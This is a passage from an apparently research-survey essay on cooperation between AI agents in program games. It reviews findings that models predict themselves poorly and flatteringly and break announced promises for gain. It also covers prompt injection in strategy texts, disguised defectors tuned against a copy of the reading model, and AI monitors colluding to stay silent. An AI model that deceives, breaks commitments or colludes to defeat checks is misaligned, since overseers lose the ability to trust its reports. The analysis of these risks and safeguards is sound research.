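The coalition's decisions are less consistent. Its text defines any strategy that won't share with it as selfish, and any strategy that shares with a selfish one as too generous. Chivalry takes from the coalition, and Mirror shares with Chivalry, so the coalition should take from Mirror, but all three judges had it share. Each judge saw only the two strategies in the round, so it couldn't have known how Mirror treats Chivalry. Applying a policy that depends on how an opponent treats third parties may therefore require more information than the opponent's text.

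Glass notes that the game is deliberately simple, with two possible decisions, single encounters and truthful descriptions of each strategy. Outside the game, he argues, a player would have to investigate an AI system to learn its real policy, and the system may be trying to look good in those tests.

### Predicting another model's choices

No published study appears to have given a language model another model's system prompt, asked it to predict that model's moves in a game, and compared the predictions with actual play. The closest studies use statistical models to make the predictions.

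In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) wrote prompts for 24 characters with different priorities, such as their own payoff, other players' payoffs or the environment. Models played these characters in three games about shared resources and common risks. Their choices broadly reflected the priorities in the prompts, but the weight they gave each one varied between models and between games, which a reader would miss if they knew only the prompt.

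The researchers also gave the characters standard tests of preferences from behavioral economics. These tests didn't consistently predict how the characters played the games, but a statistical model fitted to play in one game retained some predictive value in the others. A player trying to predict a language model may therefore learn more from its past moves in a similar game than from its answers to a questionnaire.

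Related questions can be more informative when they concern the same decision. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) predicts models' decisions from their answers to questions about probabilities. The predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in responses for highly capable models and much less for weaker ones.

Knowledge of one model may also carry over to another. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), researchers fitted short programs to each player's moves in a game. The programs transferred well between Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1, but GPT OSS 120B and the human players behaved differently. The researchers readjusted each program's numerical settings for each new player, so only the general form of the strategy transferred.

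Testing whether a model uses an opponent's prompt to predict the opponent's behavior would require a control in which the model doesn't see the prompt. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a model asked to predict another model's outputs from an explanation can do so without using the explanation. Similarly, a model could ignore an opponent's prompt and still correctly predict that the opponent will cooperate, because most models would cooperate in that situation.

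### Asking the model what it would do

A player could also ask the opposing model to predict itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* on twelve models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. They measured how often each model showed a given behavior under different conditions, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and compared these rates with the model's own predictions. The table gives average correlations over nine evaluations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

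| Information given | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured behavior in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28, another model with the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, asked about AI agents in general |

Models did no better when they predicted themselves than when they described a typical AI agent. Averaging the measured behavior of other models, without querying the target model, gave a correlation of 0.53. The frontier models, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were no better at identifying what was distinctive about themselves. Self-predictions were also flattering, with rates of harmful behaviors 15 percentage points lower than those the models predicted for AI agents in general.

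Earlier studies were more favorable. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models trained to predict their own answers outperformed other models trained to predict the same answers. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that such comparisons are hard to interpret because the models differ in other ways. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own record could improve some predictions, but the training also changed the behavior being predicted.

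None of the nine evaluations is a program game, but they are still a reason not to rely on a model's account of its own policy, especially when the model benefits from appearing cooperative.

### Stated policy and actual moves

A model may also announce a move and then make a different one. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), models that publicly announced their intended action in a game broke that promise in 56.6% of scenarios on average. In games with two possible actions, they took more than 70% of the opportunities to gain by breaking a promise. Their written reasoning usually didn't mention that they were doing so. The researchers searched systematically for situations where a model could break its promise, so these rates may be higher than in ordinary play.

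Formal agreements don't remove the problem. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had models negotiate contracts and then carry them out over several steps. The models frequently violated the terms for extra profit, even when the terms were easy to satisfy.

Models are more consistent when they state a decision and carry it out themselves. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that models playing poker almost always made the move they had just decided on, but that decision often didn't follow from their own reasoning. If this holds outside poker, a final decision such as "I will play C now" is better evidence of the next move than a general rule the model says it follows. The poker models were not making promises to an opponent, which may explain much of the difference from the first study.

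Several other studies describe ways in which a policy can fail between the text and the move:

- A model may know what a value requires and not act on it. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models were better at picking the action that fit a value than at choosing it while playing someone who holds that value. The drop reached 6.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- A model may judge the game correctly and still choose badly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that accurate beliefs translated only weakly into good moves. For GPT-5.4 mini, this gap largely closed in games with two actions and reopened with three.
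- Nothing may force a model to follow its plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes common systems in which one component writes a plan and another receives it but remains free to depart from it.
- The model may be unable to do what it promises. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that were impossible from the start because of how someone set up the model. For example, a model without memory between matches can't keep a promise to punish past defectors.

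Only the last of these is likely to be visible to a reader who knows both the policy and the opponent's setup.

### Cooperating because the opponent is similar

Players may not need to read an opponent's policy if they know that the opponent decides as they do. Tennenholtz's exact-copy program uses the extreme case, in which both programs have identical text. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues gave models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

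In their formal model, if one player changes its move, the other makes the same change with probability b. With the payoffs used earlier, two cooperating players each get 3. A player who switches to defecting gets 1 with probability b and 5 otherwise, an average of 5 − 4b. Switching therefore doesn't raise the player's average payoff once b reaches 1/2. Philosophers disagree about this reasoning, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

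Without a score, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine models cooperated more as the score rose, and reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but not at all at higher scores. Each result comes from ten samples, so ten cooperative answers out of ten are compatible with a true defection rate of up to about 26%.

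The models mostly ignored where the score came from. Kundu and colleagues told five of them which test had produced it, and in some cases described a test that compared random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognized these random scores as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. An opponent who can supply or influence the score could exploit this.

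Models are also poor judges of how similar other models are to them. When they read another model's answers and explanations, they usually rated that model as highly similar to themselves, even on a set of difficult exam questions where the models' answers agreed much less often.

The outcome depended heavily on where the similarity score came from. The researchers calculated similarity from real answers and then had the models play each other. The results below show how much of the possible gain from mutual cooperation the models achieved.

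| Test used to measure similarity | Score from agreement of answers | Score judged by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult exam questions | 2% | 62% |
| Moral choices | 73% | 73% |
| Personality traits | 71% | 63% |

With the exam questions, the models cooperated much more when they judged the similarity themselves, although their judgments fit the actual answers worse. High cooperation therefore doesn't mean that the models predicted each other well.

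### Text addressed to the reader

An author can also write text meant to control the reader's verdict instead of describing the strategy. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. Unlike a misleading comment, an injected instruction is meant to change what the reader does, so the reader may never check the text's claims.

Such text can sit in a program's comments or strings, or anywhere in a written policy. A parser can delete comments from code, but no similar tool can separate the honest part of a prose policy from the rest. Some honest policies also depend on the opponent's words. Under Chivalry, the judge must adopt the recipient's strategy as its own, so the recipient's text legitimately becomes an instruction. Anti-exploiter depends on whether the recipient's strategy could be described as kind, and an author may be able to meet that condition through wording alone.

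Glass's prompt tells the judge to follow only the dictator's strategy and presents the recipient's strategy as numbered lines. The rules also ban secret handshakes, which are phrases that let allied strategies recognize each other. The tournament had no hostile entries designed to test these protections, so its results don't show how well they work.

In general, marking text as untrusted, training models to ignore instructions in it, and screening it with a second model all make known attacks less successful. None of these defenses is reliable against an author who can keep revising the text until it gets through. Filters can also block honest text: Chivalry's harmless strategy triggered the safety filters that refused eight of Fable's rounds.

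A player who has an opponent's code can run it to check a language model's prediction of its behavior. If the opponent is described by a prompt, the player can instead run the opponent's own model with that prompt many times. This requires access to that model, which may still behave differently in a context the player didn't try.

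## What reading errors do to cooperation

A player who reads an opponent's program or policy will sometimes misjudge it. Cooperation can survive a fairly high rate of such errors, as long as opponents can't find out in advance which programs the reader gets wrong. The small model below shows why for a single round with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It is a new calculation, not a published result.

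### An error-rate model

Each player submits a program that cooperates if its reader judges the opponent cooperative and defects otherwise. Call such a program honest. Let a be the rate of false trust among defectors, and b the rate of false suspicion among honest programs. The two players' readers make their errors independently. When two honest programs meet, four things can happen:

| Outcome | Probability | Player 1's points |
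|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | (1 − b)² | 3 |
| Only player 1 cooperates | b(1 − b) | 0 |
| Only player 2 cooperates | b(1 − b) | 5 |
| Both defect | b² | 1 |

Player 1's average is 3(1 − b)² + 5b(1 − b) + b², which simplifies to 3 − b − b². If player 1 instead submits a disguised program that always defects, it gets 5 with probability a and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4a. Honest play is stable, meaning that neither player gains by switching to the disguise, when

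a ≤ (2 − b − b²)/4.

When b is 0.1, an honest player averages 2.89 points and outscores a disguised defector as long as a, the share of disguised defectors mistaken for cooperators, is below about 0.47. For example, if both error rates were 12%, the overall error rate of the best model on SPARC, an honest player would average 2.87 points and a disguised defector 1.48.

False suspicion mainly hurts the player under suspicion. If player 1's reader has a false-suspicion rate of b₁ and player 2's has a rate of b₂, player 1's average score is 3 + 2b₁ − 3b₂ − b₁b₂. Player 1's score rises with its own reader's false suspicion because player 1 then defects against a program that usually cooperates. A program whose reader suspects everyone always defects, so an opponent has to judge the reader as well as the few lines of code that call it.

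The philosopher David Gauthier studied a similar problem in *Morals by Agreement*. He argued that it is rational to be disposed to cooperate with others who share that disposition, even if people can only partly see each other's dispositions. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds the possibility that a cooperator is exploited by accident and examines how visible dispositions must be. He concludes that the argument still fails as an account of strategic choice, and can be said to work only for a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The error-rate model has the same weakness if *a* is a fixed number, because a rational opponent would try to raise it.

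### Testing disguises before play

Suppose the reader is deterministic, so it always gives the same verdict on the same text, and the opponent has a copy of it. The opponent can then write several disguised defectors, test each on the copy, and submit one that passes. If each defector passes independently with probability 0.12, the chance that at least one of n passes is 1 − 0.88ⁿ, or about 72% for ten defectors.

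An opponent whose disguises all fail can either defect anyway or submit an honest program. The table shows its average points in each case when b is 0.1.

| Disguises tested | Chance that one passes | Defects anyway | Falls back on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1.48 | 3.14 |
| 5 | 47% | 2.89 | 3.89 |
| 10 | 72% | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 20 | 92% | 4.69 | 4.84 |

An opponent that defects even when its tests fail needs more than five attempts to beat the 2.89 points of honest play. An opponent that plays honestly after a failed test gains from the first attempt, because the failure loses it no points. If opponents can test without penalty, honest play is therefore unstable at any false-trust rate above zero.

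More accurate reading only slows an opponent's search for a defecting program that will be trusted. At a false-trust rate of 2%, the opponent needs 32 attempts before it gains from deviating, and at 0.1% it needs 640. A language model can write that many variants of a short program automatically.

Average accuracy is the right measure when opponents write their programs without considering the reader, because the reader then misreads those programs at roughly its average error rate. An opponent who searches for the reader's mistakes submits only programs from the 12% that the reader gets wrong. The reader's reliability against that opponent depends on how hard it is to find one mistake, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

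### Changing the assumptions

The disguises may not pass or fail independently. If all ten use the same trick, the reader may catch every one. Suppose there is an even chance that the reader is immune to the trick, and otherwise each disguise has a 24% chance of passing. The average is still 12%, but the chance that at least one of the ten passes falls from 72% to 47%. Learning from failures can raise that chance, because an author who sees why a disguise failed can make the next one more likely to pass, as Schefold did when designing contracts to mislead Claude Opus.

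The two players' readers may also make correlated errors, especially if both use the same model. If the readers always err together on a pair of honest programs, both players defect when that happens, and each averages 3 − 2b instead of 3 − b − b². With b at 0.1, this lowers the limit on a only from 0.47 to 0.45. Shared mistakes do more harm when they let one disguise work against many players.

A randomized reader removes some of the benefit of testing. If every disguise has a 12% chance of passing each reading, one that passed a test still has only a 12% chance in the match. But disguises are unlikely to be equally good. Suppose nine of them pass 5% of the time and the tenth passes 75% of the time, which again averages 12%. Testing each one twenty times would almost certainly reveal the best, and submitting it would earn 4 points on average. A majority vote over many readings makes the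 verdict more accurate on most programs, but also makes it predictable again.

If a player keeps its reader private, the opponent has to test disguises on a substitute. Deviating then benefits the opponent only if a disguise that fools the substitute also fools the real reader more than 47% of the time. Kundu and colleagues cite research which found that models from different companies make similar errors and are vulnerable to similar attacks, so hiding which leading model is the reader may not protect a player much. In a program game, secrecy also gives the opponent less reason to cooperate, because the opponent can't tell a program that consults a hidden reader from one that treats every opponent as a likely defector.

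Charging for each attempt can restore stability. An attempt with a 12% chance of raising the score from 2.89 to 5 is worth about 0.25 points. In general, honest play is stable if the charge is at least a(2 + b + b²) points, so a more accurate reader lowers the charge needed. Without an added charge, attempts are cheap. SPARC's experiments collected more than 15,000 model verdicts for less than $50, or under a third of a cent each. If a point is worth $1, that price would deter a search only if the false-trust rate were below about 0.16%, leaving aside the cost of writing the disguises.

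Repeated play changes the result most. Suppose the players read each other once, each round is followed by another with probability 0.8, and each player defects for good after the other's first defection. If b is 0.1, an honest player averages 13.4 points over the whole game. A defector whose disguise always works gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 9. Honest play is stable against even a perfect disguise if the chance of another round is at least 57%. This protection disappears if both players know which round is the last, or if a defector can return under a new name.

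### Is reading code reliable enough?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that code is a promising basis for cooperation between agents that serve different people. Training every agent to be kind isn't enough, because an agent with access to someone's bank account shouldn't be generous without permission. If agents submit programs, each can protect its owner's interests and still show that it will reciprocate. Others can inspect and test such a program, and sometimes formally verify it, which is much harder to do with a neural network's weights. Regulators and security teams could also audit it. The best models' scores on SPARC support this view, as does the finding that agents told to deceive did not score substantially higher than their opponents.

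Glass thinks analyzing an opponent's code is too fragile to rely on. He points out that the classic programs compare code rather than analyze it, and that cooperation by proof has worked only for agents written in a special logical language. For programs in general, he considers formal verification of a hostile opponent "hopeless in practice". He cites the 2013 tournament, in which the top three programs ignored their opponents' code. A player today could submit a program that uses an AI system to summarize the opponent's strategy and then acts on the summary. In his view, this makes the program "vestigial", so players might as well exchange written strategies. That is also closer to ordinary life, where people learn about an organization by investigating it.

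Neither argument is conclusive. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, both agents ran the same model, so a deceptive agent could in principle have tested disguises on a copy of its opponent. The procedure did not include this step, so the results provide little evidence about opponents that test their disguises first. Lin and colleagues want practical safeguards because both cooperative and deceptive programs appeared in these games.

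The 2013 tournament only weakly supports Glass, because it took place before language models could read code and luck explains much of its ranking. Exchanging prose instead of code still lets an author search by testing different wordings on a copy of the judge, and it prevents the player from running the opponent's program. Glass's own tournament avoids misrepresentation because the written strategy determines the move.

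Current error rates on ordinary strategy programs look low enough for cooperation in a game with these payoffs, provided opponents can't test their programs on the model that reads them. If they can, a player needs a method that doesn't depend on a model's judgment, such as mechanical checks on programs written in a restricted language.

### Partial information about the opponent

Players often know something about each other without seeing any code. They may have questioned the other's model, or know only which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief, which lists the programs its opponent might be and the probability of each. Each program also has a caution level, and it cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a combined probability at or above that level. For example, a program with a caution level of 0.8 cooperates if those opponents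 have a combined probability of 0.85.

They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The programs that were hard to tell apart were those that behave similarly in one set of experiments and those with similar code in another. Players could choose from eight programs, including a constant defector and DupocBot. For each level of transparency and caution, the researchers calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs with above-average scores became more common.

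More transparency led to more cooperation, usually with a sudden jump. At a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. The similarity to the limit of 0.47 in the error-rate model is a coincidence. More cautious programs needed more transparency to cooperate. At a caution level of 0.5, cooperation began at a transparency of 0.14 when the confusion came from similar behavior and at 0.07 when it came from similar code. At a caution level of 1, cooperation required full transparency.

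The exceptions were a few low levels of transparency, where populations cycled without settling. The sharp threshold depends on what the researchers assumed about two match results that nobody has proved. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but there was no longer a single clear threshold.

These programs come from a fixed list, and nobody can add a defector designed to look like DupocBot, so the experiments are closer to the case in which opponents don't search. An author with a disguise that passes can change a program's move without changing what the other player sees. If both players can always do this, the theorem mentioned earlier applies and both defect. Duclaux and colleagues extend this reasoning to tests that only observe behavior. Such tests deter defection only if a program can't distinguish them from the real match.

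### Cooperation as collusion

Cooperation between two players can harm someone else. Duclaux and colleagues focus mainly on AI systems that people use to check each other, for example by having one model look for flaws in another's answers. If each system gains by reporting the other, but both do better when neither reports than when both do, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation then means that both stay silent, so the check fails. Duclaux and colleagues call this collusion and suggest that designers of such checks control how much the systems can learn about each other.

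In the error-rate model, a designer who wants to prevent collusion would try to raise false trust above the limit, or lower the limit by increasing false suspicion. With false suspicion (b) at 0.5, the limit on false trust (a) falls to 0.31. But hiding information from the systems may also prevent cooperation that people want. Duclaux and colleagues caution that much work remains before their theory applies to real models, which are far more complicated than the eight programs.

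*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) studies language models in two games, one about sharing network resources and one in which competing firms choose how much to produce. The models tended to cooperate when they could. Between firms, cooperation usually means colluding to produce less, which raises prices for customers. According to the paper, some earlier studies also found prices above the competitive level, while others found behavior closer to random choice, and its own results depend on the prompts and models used. The models did not read each other's code, so blocking access to code would not be enough to prevent this kind of collusion.

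### Arrangements that need less reading

The simplest alternative is for both players to submit the same published text of Tennenholtz's exact-copy program. This requires no interpretation, but *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* points out that it is brittle.

Players can also change the game so that a mistake about the opponent matters less. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this with six language models in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model had instructions to maximize its own points, and none saw another's code.

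- With repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and saw the last three rounds.
- With reputation, players changed partners every round and saw a new partner's recent record. In one version, they also saw the records of that partner's past partners.
- With a mediator, players could let a third party choose their move according to a plan that everyone could read.
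- With contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on their moves.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which more successful models became more common.

| Arrangement | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
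| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

All these arrangements allow cooperation in equilibrium, but Tewolde and colleagues note that mutual defection remains an equilibrium. They did not test code reading, so the table can't show whether an arrangement works better than code reading with a given error rate.

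When a game is repeated, a model can rely on a record of what a program did instead of judging the program itself. That record can also contain errors. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) shows mathematically that cooperation based on a partner's past behavior can survive mistakes in observing it if a small share of the population is committed to fixed behavior. But a record doesn't help if models use it badly. In Tewolde and colleagues' reputation setting, models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

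With a mediator, players need to read only one public plan instead of every opponent's program. A plan for the Prisoner's Dilemma could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Because everyone uses the same plan, it is worth checking thoroughly. In the experiment, the models proposed plans and voted on them. GPT-4o did badly, partly because it sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but then chose at random to stay unpredictable. Glass describes the judge in his game as a mediator without a strategy, since it only carries out what the players wrote.

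**Deposits** let a player's move be checked after the match instead of predicted before it. Suppose each player deposits 2.1 points and loses them to the other player if it defects while the other cooperates. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 2.9 points instead of 5, less than the 3 for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 2.1 instead of 0, more than the 1 for mutual defection. Cooperation is the better move either way, so neither player needs to predict the other. Someone must hold the deposits and observe the moves, but recording a move is far easier than predicting it.

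Tewolde and colleagues' contracts are the closest test of deposits. The contracts worked best overall, but the gains were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues add that payments aren't always possible, because a transfer can't make up for some losses.

**A trusted verifier** could read and run each program, then certify those that cooperate with other certified programs. Players would only have to check the certificate. An individual player can't keep its tests secret without making its own program harder to read, but the verifier could keep its tests secret and leave the players' programs readable. It could also limit the number of submissions. If each player gets one submission and the verifier wrongly certifies 12% of disguised defectors, a defector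 averages 1.48 points, the same as before anyone could test disguises. If submissions are free and unlimited, opponents can search for the verifier's mistakes, and a single disguise that passes will work against every player who trusts the verifier.
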